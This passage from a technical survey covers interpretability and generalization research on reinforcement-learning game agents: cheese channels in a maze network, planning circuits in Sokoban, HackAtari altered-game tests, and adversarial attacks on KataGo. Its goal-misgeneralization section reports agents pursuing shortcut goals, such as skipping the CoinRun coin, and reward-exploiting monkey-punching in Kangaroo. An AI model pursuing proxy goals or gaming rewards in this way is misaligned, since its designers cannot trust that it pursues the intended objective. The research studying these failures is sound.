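Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, applied this test to a network that steers a mouse through random mazes to a piece of cheese. The network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million weights, and another group had trained it with PPO. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes ignores it and heads for that corner.

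The researchers first tested whether they could predict this choice. They collected 5,239 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a point they call the decision square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A formula using three distances predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time. The most useful was the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, without which accuracy fell to 75.9%. The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese also helped slightly, even though the formula already included the number of steps. If the mouse's choice depended only on the length of its route, that straight-line distance should not have improved the prediction.

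Mini and colleagues then examined a layer about halfway through the network. This layer has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of values. They moved the cheese around a maze and looked at the channels by eye. In 11 channels, the region of high activity moved with the cheese.

The researchers tested these channels by replacing their activity with activity from a different maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, activity from a maze with the cheese in the same place should have no effect, and activity from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should redirect the mouse. Across 200 mazes, the most probable action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese's position differed and in 11% when it was the same. The channels therefore affect the choice mainly through the cheese's position, but either they also carry other information or mixing activity from two mazes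 disturbs the later layers.

In a second comparison, which gave a weaker result, Mini and colleagues averaged the change in action probabilities over every free square in 30 mazes. Replacing the 11 channels changed the probabilities by 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place and by 1.26% when it was in a random place, so most of the effect did not depend on the cheese's position. Replacing 11 randomly chosen channels changed them by 0.60% and 0.54%. These averages include many squares where the cheese's position hardly matters, so they may hide large changes at a few junctions.

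### Redirecting the mouse

In one experiment, Mini and colleagues changed only one of the layer's 32,768 values. They set one position in channel 55, one of the 11 channels, to +5.5, and the mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze instead of to the cheese.

To measure this, they calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves along the shortest path to a target. For a path of four moves with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, this is the fourth root of their product, about 0.78. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares with the cheese removed, the average over all targets was 0.647 when they changed channel 55 and 0.695 when they changed all 11 channels. These averages describe single moves, not how often the mouse reaches the target. If every move on a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would complete the path without a detour about 1% of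 the time, though it might still reach the target by a longer route.

Putting real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of detecting cheese. Targets far from the route between the starting square and the top right corner were harder to reach. When the researchers inserted activity from a maze with the cheese at the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right corner. The edit changes where the network detects cheese but doesn't remove its preference for the top right corner, which often determines the mouse's path when the apparent cheese is far away.

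The researchers also subtracted a "cheese vector", the difference between the layer's activity with and without cheese when the mouse is at its starting square. In 100 mazes, this made moves towards the cheese much less likely. At the starting square, this result is guaranteed, because subtracting the difference leaves exactly the activity the layer would have without cheese. The same vector usually had the same effect after the mouse had moved, which was not guaranteed. It also worked in other mazes if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Adding the vector did not make the mouse more likely to seek cheese.

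Adding a similar vector for the top right corner increased the agent's tendency to go there, but subtracting it did not reduce that tendency. These vectors therefore do not reliably adjust the strength of a goal in both directions.

### Walls, paths and several goals

Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, examined earlier layers of the same kind of maze agent. In the first layer, channels responded to walls, paths and corners, but none responded specifically to the mouse or the cheese. In a later layer, several channels responded near the mouse, but none responded to the cheese alone. This is consistent with the cheese channels if the cheese signal forms in a layer after these. The evidence is mostly visual inspection of a few mazes. In the example for the later layer, the mouse was in the top right corner, so those channels may have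 been responding to the corner.

Trim and Grayston also removed the cheese and found that the mouse still headed for the corner. In one maze, where a step left led towards the corner and a step up did not, it chose left with 96% probability. A simple preference for moving up therefore can't explain its behaviour.

Cheese is the only target in these mazes, so a channel that marks cheese would look the same as one that marks the current target. The two can be told apart in Heist, because the target changes as the agent collects keys. In the Heist agent described earlier, the shared channels in the later layers responded to each object at a different strength.

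The experimenter tested whether these strengths matter in a cross-shaped maze with one object in each arm and no locks. Normally the agent took the blue key first in 93% of trials. Adding 4.8 to every value in the last convolutional layer made it take the green key first in 94%, and subtracting 5.8 made it take the red key first in 52%. In the second layer, adding just 0.30 made it take the red key first in 75%. The agent still found its way through the maze, but nobody could predict which object a given change would make it take first.

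Many values are strongly negative in regions the agent has not visited and rise towards zero as it collects the objects there. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over a game. This partly explains the effect of raising all the values, which imitates a later stage, when the blue key is gone and the green one is next. It does not explain why lowering them favours the red key.

A more precise intervention set the activity to zero in three of the maze's four arms. The agent then went to the remaining arm every time, although the maze had not changed. It avoided the altered arms even after the experimenter shuffled the objects, and changing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce this effect. These channels seem to mark places worth visiting, regardless of the object there.

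The evidence thus only partly supports the idea that each object has its own channel. A single channel can track the cheese closely enough that changing it redirects the mouse, and some channels in the first layer of the Heist agent identify one kind of key. But the cheese signal is spread over at least 11 channels, and in the later layers of the Heist agent the same channels serve several goals. An analyst who found a channel that responded to the blue key while that key was the target could easily mistake a general signal for a blue key detector.

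### Plans in a Sokoban agent

Maze agents can do well by heading for a visible target, but a Sokoban player has to consider how a push will affect later moves. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested whether a Sokoban agent's internal activity contains plans for later moves. The agent is model-free, meaning its designers gave it no separate program for predicting the results of its moves. It has three convolutional layers with memory and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels that match the board square by square.

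The researchers labeled every square with the direction from which the player will next enter it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. If either event never happens again in that game, its label is "never". The researchers could assign the labels only after the game was over, so a probe that predicts them is using information about the agent's future moves.

Each probe receives the 32 numbers at one square and has only 160 weights. Most squares have the label "never", so a probe that always gave that answer would have high accuracy. The researchers therefore used a score that weights all five labels equally, and the probes scored far higher than baselines trained on the board itself.

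When drawn on the board, the predictions usually form connected paths from boxes to targets. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, paths grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent sometimes replaces a blocked route with a longer one. When they made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a level, the predictions became more accurate, although the board had not changed. The predictions would not improve this way if the agent had a fixed response to each screen.

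The researchers then tried to change the agent's plans. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activity on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction to the activity at the start of the long route. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, and how often it did so when they added random numbers of similar size instead.

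| Layer changed | Player's route, probe weights | Player's route, random | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random numbers also worked fairly often, perhaps because any disturbance that steers the agent away from the short route leaves only the long one. The probe weights still worked much better in most cases, though the advantage was smaller for boxes in the first layer. Together with the predictions, this is good evidence that the agent's moves depend on activity that represents later moves.

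### Path channels and plan-extension kernels

Bush and colleagues showed that the network forms plans and that these affect its actions, but not how it builds them. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of this process in the weights of another Sokoban agent with the same design. They inspected all 96 channels and labelled 59 as *path channels*. Twenty of these hold planned box moves, ten hold planned player moves, and 29 combine several directions. High activity in a "box right" channel at a given square means that a box on that square will be pushed right. Some channels hold moves up to about ten steps ahead and others hold later ones, so the network can store two pushes in different directions from the same square.

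The network builds a plan in four stages.

1. Filters that respond to boxes, targets and the player activate a few neighbouring squares in the path channels.
2. *Plan-extension kernels*, which are small grids of weights connecting path channels, spread this activity square by square. Some extend a path forwards from a box and others backwards from a target. Weaker kernels pass activity from one direction's channel to another's, which adds a turn.
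3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity. The same kernels carry it back along the path and erase the last part of a blocked route, so an alternative can take over.
4. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one survives.

In a straight corridor with a box on square 1 and a target on square 6, activity in the "box right" channel starts at square 1, because the box has to leave it, and at square 5, where the last push moves the box onto the target. The activity then extends to squares 2 and 4, and next to square 3, where the two ends meet. If there were a wall on square 4, negative activity would spread back from it, and the network could choose a path that turned earlier.

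Several interventions support this account. To test whether the channels act as memory, Taufeeque and colleagues set the channels' previous values to zero at each step and let the network recompute them from the current observation. Doing this to the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced the share by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

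They also used 10,000 recorded moves to test whether editing channels could make the agent take a different action. This succeeded in 86.3% of cases for the channels for planned box moves, up to 99.7% for those that hold the next action, and only 53.2% for those for the player's path. The researchers attribute the last result to cases where the player is pushing a box and the box channels determine the move.

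These results also show that probes can be misleading. Editing with probe weights succeeded 82.5% of the time for box moves but only 20.7% for player moves. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the probes had put weight on channels that only correlate with the plan. The disadvantage of using probe weights is clear for player moves but too small to mean much for box moves.

To test the third stage, they changed negative activity next to a planned path to positive. This stopped the path from fading in 85.1% of cases for the long-term channels and 48.9% for the short-term ones. In a separate level, the agent kept trying to connect its path straight through the wall.

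The mechanism also explains why the agent usually prefers short routes. Activity spreads at a limited speed, so a short path normally connects first. Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network a head start on two routes of 7 and 13 squares, so that each had only two squares left to connect to the target. The network chose the longer one. This suggests that the agent's rule is closer to "take the route that connects first with the strongest signal" than to "take the shortest route".

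### Why plans fade on large boards

The Sokoban agent trained only on boards of 10 by 10 squares, including the outer wall. It solves some larger boards, but Taufeeque and colleagues designed a level that it solves at 20 by 20 and fails at 30 by 30 and 40 by 40. They found that it failed at the largest size because activity in the path channels faded after 10 to 15 squares, so the two ends of the plan never met.

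As a made-up example of how this can happen, suppose each extension passed on 85% of the activity. Only about 9% would be left after 15 squares. That might be enough on a small board, where paths are short. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 would raise the share to 102%, so the signal would no longer fade. The network's squashing functions would keep it from growing without limit.

Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update the agent's memory by 1.2, without further training, and the agent solved the 40 by 40 level. The largest zigzag level it could solve grew from 15 by 15 to 25 by 25. The paper's main text gives a factor of 1.4 for the 40 by 40 level, but the appendix gives 1.2 and shows a network with a factor of 1.4 stuck in a loop. Stronger signals carry plans further but also make wrong paths harder to erase.

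The network's output layers fit only the original board size, so for larger boards the researchers also replaced these layers with a probe that predicts the original network's next action with 77.9% accuracy. This replacement could cause some of the failures on large boards. It can't fully explain the failure on the 40 by 40 level, because the plan fades before it reaches the probe and strengthening the plan fixes the failure.

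Failures to transfer are rarely explained this completely. The agent has learned a path-building method that would work on any board, but its weights carry a signal only about as far as the training boards required.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found signs of look-ahead in the move-choosing network of the chess engine Leela, which they ran without the engine's search program. In hard puzzles that the network solves, they replaced the network's activity on the square where the player's second move will land. This made the first move much less likely, enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. A probe predicted the second move with 92% accuracy. A follow-up, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), reports effects up to the seventh move, counting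 both players' moves, though the probe's accuracy there is low.

A network can contain such a mechanism and still choose the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) fed the activity of Leela's intermediate layers into its output stage to see which move each layer's activity would produce. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output did not. The look-ahead signals were present in these puzzles and still affected the output, but the network shifted towards safer moves in the late layers. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed the activity against this shift, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. In 97.0% of them, the network's value estimate had favoured the correct move.

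### Sparse autoencoders

When channels respond to several things at once, researchers may try to separate the mixture with a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a second network that turns an activity *h* into a longer list of features *z*, most of them zero, and then rebuilds *h* from the list. In its basic form, training minimizes

‖ĥ − h‖² + β Σ zⱼ,

where ĥ is the rebuilt activity, zⱼ is the strength of feature *j*, which is never negative, and β sets the penalty for using many features. Suppose a coin adds (1, 1) to the activity of two units and a wall adds (1, −1). An activity of (3, 1) then contains two units of coin and one of wall, although neither of the original units stands for either object.

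In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied the method to an agent that plays the Game of Hidden Rules. The agent sorts nine objects into four buckets, and after each move it learns only whether the game accepts the move. One of two hidden rules assigns each shape to a bucket. Circles, for example, go into bucket 0 under the first rule and bucket 1 under the second. No shape goes into the same bucket under both rules, so one well-chosen move reveals which rule applies. The agent often tries one rule first and switches if the game rejects the move.

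Some features match this strategy. One is active at the start of a game when the agent puts a circle into bucket 1, a guess that is right about half the time. Another is active when the agent correctly puts a square into bucket 2.

Tan and colleagues also selected features that were at least 80% precise, meaning that when the feature was active, the agent had chosen a given shape or bucket at least 80% of the time. At least one selected feature was active in 78.5% of the choices of a given shape and in all the choices of a given bucket. But because the features' false alarms add up, the agent had chosen a given bucket only 51.3% of the time when any feature in that bucket's group was active. If the four buckets were equally common, a signal that was always on would be right 25% of the time.

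Training also rewards this autoencoder for predicting the agent's action scores, which makes features that match chosen shapes and buckets less surprising. Tan and colleagues did not change any features during play. Their results show that the information is present, but switching off the feature for a first guess might not affect the agent's strategy.

The Heist experimenter changed individual features of a sparse autoencoder, and many of these features could each redirect the agent towards several different objects, much as the original channels had. Poor reconstruction can't explain this, because the agent performed at 99% to 102% of its usual level when it ran on the autoencoder's reconstructed activity.

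### Artificial activity and selected channels

An intervention can put the network into a state that never occurs in play. In Heist, most of the edits to a single channel at one point that redirected the agent needed values beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activity. Such edits show what the later layers can respond to, which may differ from what they respond to in ordinary games. Setting activity to zero in one arm of the maze is better evidence, because zero is within the normal range.

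The results also depend on the choice of edit. Mini and colleagues tuned the value of +5.5 by hand on one maze. They found the cheese channels by eye, so they may have missed channels that carry the cheese's position in a less visible form. A failed edit is hard to interpret because, if two channels carry the same signal, silencing either one may change nothing even though the network uses both.

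Researchers have studied few networks this closely. Mini and colleagues checked the mouse's choices in more than a dozen networks but traced the cheese channels in only one, and most of the Heist results come from a single snapshot of one agent. The Sokoban findings have more support because Taufeeque and colleagues found similar path channels and kernels in four more training runs, and Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a network without the same kind of memory. Even in the best-studied Sokoban agent, 21 of the 96 channels have no label, and nobody can yet explain when the agent switches from one box to another or why moving an obstacle slightly can change its plan.

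## Tests in altered games

An experimenter can test an agent by changing one thing in the game, such as the colour of a car or the behaviour of an opponent, and seeing whether the agent still plays well with the same weights. Unlike editing the network's internal signals, this doesn't require access to the network or a good idea of which signal to edit. If the altered game is no harder than the original, extra difficulty can't explain a fall in the score.

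The most informative changes to a game separate two things that always appeared together in training, such as the coin and the end of the level in CoinRun.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found a shortcut even in a game as simple as Pong. They found it by reading the decision tree of a SCoBot, an agent whose inputs are named objects and relations. The tree chose its move from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

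Pong's built-in opponent follows the ball up and down with a small delay, so the heights of its paddle and the ball are more than 99% correlated. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle the more reliable signal. An agent can therefore hit the ball by copying its opponent's movements.

To check this, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. SCoBots and ordinary convolutional networks had both learned the normal game well, but both fell to the level of random play when the opponent was hidden. In a second version, the opponent returns the ball and then stands still until the agent hits it back. Neither change affects the ball's flight or the scoring, and a player who watches the ball should find a motionless opponent easier to beat.

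For both PPO and DQN agents, heat maps had marked the ball and both paddles, as one would expect of an agent that plays properly. But the maps could not show that the agent was using the opponent's paddle to locate the ball.

*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already raised this suspicion, using a custom version of Pong with two kinds of opponent. One tracked the ball only as it approached and otherwise moved up and down at random. The other tracked the ball constantly, as the Atari opponent does. Agents trained against the constant tracker did better, and often won with 21 points after about 6,000 training iterations. The paper suggests that these agents used the opponent's paddle as an extra indicator of the ball's position, and considers them unsuitable for matches against people.

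### HackAtari

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of test to many other games. Its software, HackAtari, offers more than 224 changes to 33 Atari games. The games' source code is not public, so HackAtari overwrites the console's memory during play. To freeze the Pong opponent, for example, it reads the ball's horizontal speed from memory and resets the opponent's paddle to its previous height whenever the ball is moving towards the agent.

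Most of the changes are meant to make a game easier or leave its difficulty alone:

- In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, all the cars stand still.
- In Space Invaders, the player's shields move one or three pixels to the right.
- In Frostbite, where the player jumps between drifting ice floes, the floes line up and stop.
- In Seaquest, the enemies disappear. In Kangaroo, the monkeys and the falling coconuts do.
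- In Boxing, the player's figure turns red.

Blüml and colleagues tested agents from six training methods on 17 games, with one to four changes to each game. The methods included DQN, PPO and IMPALA, which collects experience from many copies of a game in parallel. These agents had trained only on the original games, for 200 million frames. The table shows scores before and after seven of the changes, and the scores of people who played the same versions.

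| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Pong, opponent frozen | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Boxing, player recoloured | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Frostbite, floes still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
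| Kangaroo, no dangers | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

When the cars in Freeway were stopped, agents trained with four of the six methods scored zero or close to it, although nothing blocked their way and they normally crossed about 30 times a game.

To compare losses across games, Blüml and colleagues subtract the score of random play. If *M* is the agent's score and *R* the score of random play, the change in performance is

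[(M_new − R_new) − (M_old − R_old)] / |M_old − R_old|.

In Pong, random play scores −20.6 both in the original game and with the frozen opponent. The DQN agent scored 39.6 points above random play in the original and 5.6 points above it with the frozen opponent, an 86% drop in its margin.

By this measure, IMPALA lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games in the main comparison. According to the paper's score tables, one of the ten is Bowling, where IMPALA's raw score rose from 45 to 62. This counts as a loss because random play outscored IMPALA in both versions of Bowling, and by more in the altered one. Averaged over all the altered games, IMPALA still scored above the human reference, which comes from professional players of the original games.

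Some changes helped the agents. When the flying enemies in StarGunner stopped moving, the DQN agent's score rose from 59,269 to 235,031. In Breakout, the effect of recolouring depended on the object. The PPO agent scored 413 with every brick turned red, compared with 391 in the unaltered game, but turning the paddle and the ball red cut its score to 4. The DQN agent also coped with red bricks, whereas Beylier and colleagues' DQN agents lost nearly all their reward when the bricks changed colour. The effect may therefore also depend on the colours chosen or on the training run.

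It is unclear why IMPALA did relatively well. Blüml and colleagues conclude that an agent's architecture matters more than its training algorithm, and their main text describes IMPALA as the only pixel-based agent with a more complex network. But according to their appendix, the PPO agents also used an IMPALA-style image network, and their performance dropped far more than IMPALA's.

The study also covers agents that receive information about objects instead of the full image. Colour changes hardly affected these agents, but they often failed when the rules of play changed. One kind receives only white boxes on a black background, which show where objects are but not what they look like. It scored 96 in Boxing both before and after the recolouring, but its score in Freeway fell from 33 to 0 when the cars stopped. SCoBots did best among the object-based agents, with losses below 30% on nine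 of the 15 games.

### People and agents on the same changes

Blüml and colleagues recruited people online to check that their changes made the games simpler. Each person played one game, with 10 to 15 minutes of practice, 15 minutes of the original version and 15 minutes of the altered one. The paper's appendix reports that 160 people finished and that the analysis kept 128, after excluding those who stopped playing or had technical trouble, but the main text gives both 128 and 134 as the number of participants.

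People improved in 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the altered version adds police cars that constantly chase the player, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze is different. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the Ms. Pac-Man players were tired, or that they had settled on a safe route that the new maze lacked. If the second explanation is right, their difficulty was similar to the agents', though much milder.

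The comparison favours people in two ways. People always played the altered version last, after at least 25 minutes with the game, so practice alone could have raised their scores. They could also keep learning during the 15 minutes of the altered game, whereas the agents' weights were fixed. The human averages are imprecise, with at least eight players per game. In the maze game Amidar, the average rose from 115 to 360, but the 95% confidence interval for the 360 is 52 to 930.

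The people were also beginners. In Pong they lost by an average of 12 points even to the frozen opponent, only slightly better than the DQN and PPO agents, which lost by 15. So the study shows that people's scores tend to rise under changes that make agents' scores fall, but not that people play the altered games well.

Each agent in this comparison had trained on a single game, so the results don't show how general-purpose models would perform in unfamiliar games.

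### Goal misgeneralization

An agent can also keep its skills in an altered game but use them to pursue a goal other than the one its designers wanted the reward to teach. This is called *goal misgeneralization*. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives several examples.

Researchers trained a PPO agent on ordinary CoinRun levels and then moved the coin to random places that it could reach. The agent still jumped over chasms and avoided buzzsaws and enemies. But it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, and collected the coin only if it happened to bump into it.

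Langosco and colleagues counted failures of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck, separately from failures of goal, in which it misses the coin but reaches the end. They also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. When 2% of the training levels had a random coin, failures of goal fell to roughly a third of their original rate. Failures of capability became more common, perhaps because looking for the coin is harder than running right.

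The same researchers tested the CoinRun agent that Hilton and colleagues had published, and it also ran past the coin. In ordinary levels the coin usually raised this agent's value estimate, but in the altered levels it generally had no positive attribution. In one recorded level, the estimate rose far more as the agent approached the right-hand wall than when the coin was in view. The network can evidently detect coins, but they seem to have raised its value estimate mainly because they indicated that the level was nearly over.

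In the first of two maze experiments, the cheese was always in the top right corner during training. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent went to the corner. In the second, by Mini and colleagues, the mouse had trained with the cheese in a wider area around that corner, and it chose the cheese more often. The more varied cheese positions may explain much of that difference.

The second maze experiment put a yellow gem in random places during training, so the agent could not use position as a clue. The agent then had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem, and it nearly always chose the star. Following either colour or shape would have led it to the yellow gem in training, so the reward gave it no reason to prefer colour. Its preference therefore depended on which was easier for this network to learn.

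In a game with keys and chests, opening a chest earns a reward and uses up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it even tried to reach the keys in the inventory display in the corner of the screen. Keys were a means to the reward, but unlike the coin's position, the number of keys was never a perfect substitute for it.

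A badly chosen reward can produce similar behaviour for a different reason. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to a captive joey, but Delfosse and colleagues found that punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. An agent that stays there to punch monkeys is doing what it was rewarded for. When the researchers added a reward for getting closer to the joey, their SCoBots completed the level. The CoinRun agent's reward already came only from the coin, and its problem arose because the training levels never separated the coin from the end of the level.

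### Small image changes and unusual opponents

Researchers have also made trained Atari agents play badly by changing the picture in ways a person would hardly notice. They use the same gradients as the simplest heat maps to shift every pixel slightly in the direction that makes the agent play worse.

An invented example shows how tiny pixel changes can reverse an agent's choice. A DQN agent receives four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. Suppose it values "left" at 10.1 and "right" at 10.0, and that changing any one pixel's brightness by 1 would change the difference between these values by 0.001. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, so 0.004 is about one step on a 256-step grey scale. Changing every pixel by 0.004 in the direction that favours "right" shifts the difference by 28,224 × 0.004 × 0.001, or about 0.11, which is enough to reverse the choice. If the directions are random,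 most of the changes cancel out, and the difference typically shifts by only about 0.0007.

An agent can therefore tolerate random noise and still be vulnerable to a change designed against it. Training on images with such changes usually makes agents more resistant to similar attacks but doesn't guarantee resistance to new ones. Researchers can learn little from this weakness about which objects an agent relies on, because the harmful change is spread over the whole screen and may not resemble anything in the game.

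Unusual opponents can test a program without any change to the picture. Researchers trained programs to beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human player. These attackers lose to amateurs at ordinary Go, but they often beat KataGo by steering the game into positions that it evaluates wrongly. In the best-known attack, the attacker surrounds a large ring-shaped group of KataGo's stones, and KataGo rates the group as safe until it can no longer be saved. People have learned to win in the same way without a computer's help.

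Every move in these games is legal, and a competent amateur can see that the group is in trouble. KataGo learned by playing against itself, which rarely produces such positions. Researchers have tried to fix the weakness by training on these positions, alternating rounds of attack and defence, and using a different kind of network. The defences helped against attacks the program had already met, but new attackers could still beat it. Even very strong play against normal opponents therefore doesn't show that a program has learned a rule that holds in every legal position.

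### Wrong reason or unfamiliar input

Blüml and colleagues argue that if an agent fails at a version of a game that people find as easy as the original or easier, it must have been choosing the right actions for the wrong reasons in the original. Failure at a harder version, they say, may only mean that the agent adapted badly.

An agent can fail in an altered game even if its method is sound, because a change that seems simple to a person can produce inputs unlike any in the network's training. A Freeway agent's training includes no stationary cars. Its filters may respond to movement across the four input frames, so stationary cars may produce activity that the later layers never received in training. The agent could therefore respond correctly to cars in the original game and still fail in the altered one. The Sokoban agent whose plans faded on large boards is a clear example, since its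 method was sound and only its signals were too weak.

Retraining helps somewhat to decide between the two explanations. In *HackAtari*, an earlier paper on the same software, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) trained PPO agents for 10 million frames on either the original or the altered version of each game. The table shows six of the games, with scores from at least three human players per game.

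| Game and change | Trained and tested on original | Trained on original, tested on altered | Trained and tested on altered | People, original → altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent frozen | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 → −12.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 → 6,149 |
| Boxing, one arm only | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 → −12.8 |
| Frostbite, floes still | 313 | 265 | 991 | 4,916 → 29,360 |
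| Kangaroo, no dangers | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 → 12,200 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 → 50,000 |

In Pong, Ms. Pac-Man and Boxing, the same kind of network can learn the altered game about as well as the original, so the low scores in the middle column must come from what the agents had learned before. The scores show that the learned rule was too narrow, but not what the rule was. An agent could score poorly because it had memorized routes through one maze, for example, or because it had watched the wrong paddle.

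The two zeros for Kangaroo and the two for Donkey Kong have another explanation. Delfosse and colleagues point out that their agents had never been rewarded for reaching the end of these levels. Removing the monkeys or barrels took away the agents' usual ways of scoring, and even with training on the altered game, they did not learn to score by reaching the end. A person can guess that the kangaroo should climb to her joey. These failures show that the agents explored too little, and they are poor evidence that the original policy used a misleading cue.

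A specific claim about a shortcut should predict how the agent will fail. Suppose the ball in Pong is at height 0.8 and the frozen opponent is at 0.2. An agent that copies its opponent will move its paddle to 0.2, one that averages the two heights will move to 0.5, and one that tracks the ball will move to 0.8. If the network fails only because the picture is unfamiliar, its errors should have no fixed relation to the opponent's height. Recording the agent's paddle position for many opponent heights would distinguish these cases, whereas several of them could produce the same final score of −15.

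A useful control is to make an equally strange change that leaves the suspected cue alone. Beylier and colleagues recoloured the score display as well as the bricks in Breakout, and only the change to the bricks mattered. The moved-coin test in CoinRun needs no separate control because the agent still runs and jumps skilfully in the altered levels. General confusion therefore can't explain why it passes the coin. This result is better evidence of what an agent learned than one in which a Freeway agent stops playing altogether.

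### Remedies

Once people know which cue is misleading, they can remove it. In the SCoBots study, Delfosse and colleagues deleted the opponent from the list of objects and trained again. The new agent won with steep shots that were hard to return. It played well both in normal Pong and with an invisible opponent, so an agent can play Pong well without seeing its opponent.

Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, tested a remedy that doesn't require anyone to know the cue. Their program finds the objects on the screen and blacks out everything else before the picture reaches the network. All their agents scored a perfect 21 in ordinary Pong. With the opponent frozen, an agent that received the normal grey picture fell to −4.4, while one that received only the objects, with their appearance intact, scored 20. An agent that received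 white boxes in place of the objects scored 11.3.

The agents that received a list of coordinates instead of a picture scored lowest, with −21 against the frozen opponent and −20.9 against the hidden one, so using named inputs did not prevent the shortcut. Blüml and colleagues suggest that convolutional filters favour objects that are close together. Unlike the opponent, the ball touches the agent's paddle, so removing the background may make it easier for a network that works on a picture to learn from the ball.

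The white-box agent scored 21 when the opponent was hidden, but only 11.3 when the opponent was visible and frozen. A visible opponent in the wrong place probably misled the agent some of the time. Unfamiliar input is a less likely explanation, because a hidden opponent is also unfamiliar and did no harm. However, scores with the frozen opponent varied widely, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 20.

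Masking can also make transfer worse. In River Raid, the player flies along a river, and blacking out the background removes the river. In the original game, the masked and unmasked agents all scored roughly 8,000 points. In a version with a straight river, the unmasked agent still scored 6,689, while the masked agents scored between 2,705 and 2,932. The masked agents had probably learned the river's usual course without seeing it. Masked agents were also vulnerable to changes in the rules of play, such as different traffic in Freeway.

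A fixed mask removes the same kinds of thing in every situation. In *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*, Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026) instead let the network learn what to leave out. They point out that earlier methods of this kind use a separate network to compute a mask from the whole picture, and that this network may fail in new levels just as the policy does.

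Their agent uses *attention* layers, in which each region of the picture can draw information from every other region. For each pair of regions, the network computes a probability that the link between them stays open, using only the features of those two regions. A change in a far corner of the screen therefore can't alter a link between two nearby regions in the first attention layer. Training adds the penalty

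(α − p)²,

where *p* is the share of all possible routes through the attention layers that remain open and α is a target, usually 0.05. If 45% of the routes are open, the penalty is 0.40², or 0.16, and it shrinks as the network closes links it doesn't need.

Horsch and colleagues trained ten agents of each kind on 200 levels of each of ten procedurally generated games, then tested them on 100 new levels. The CoinRun experiments showed that training on more levels also improves transfer, but this study kept the number fixed. The table gives average scores for five of the games.

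| Game | Convolutional network, new levels | Ordinary attention, new levels | Attention with image mask, new levels | Sparse attention, new levels | Sparse attention, training levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodgeball | 2.19 | 3.85 | 4.86 | 10.95 | 13.24 |
| Chaser | 6.12 | 2.71 | 2.25 | 8.73 | 9.33 |
| Heist | 1.98 | 2.62 | 2.74 | 4.12 | 8.36 |
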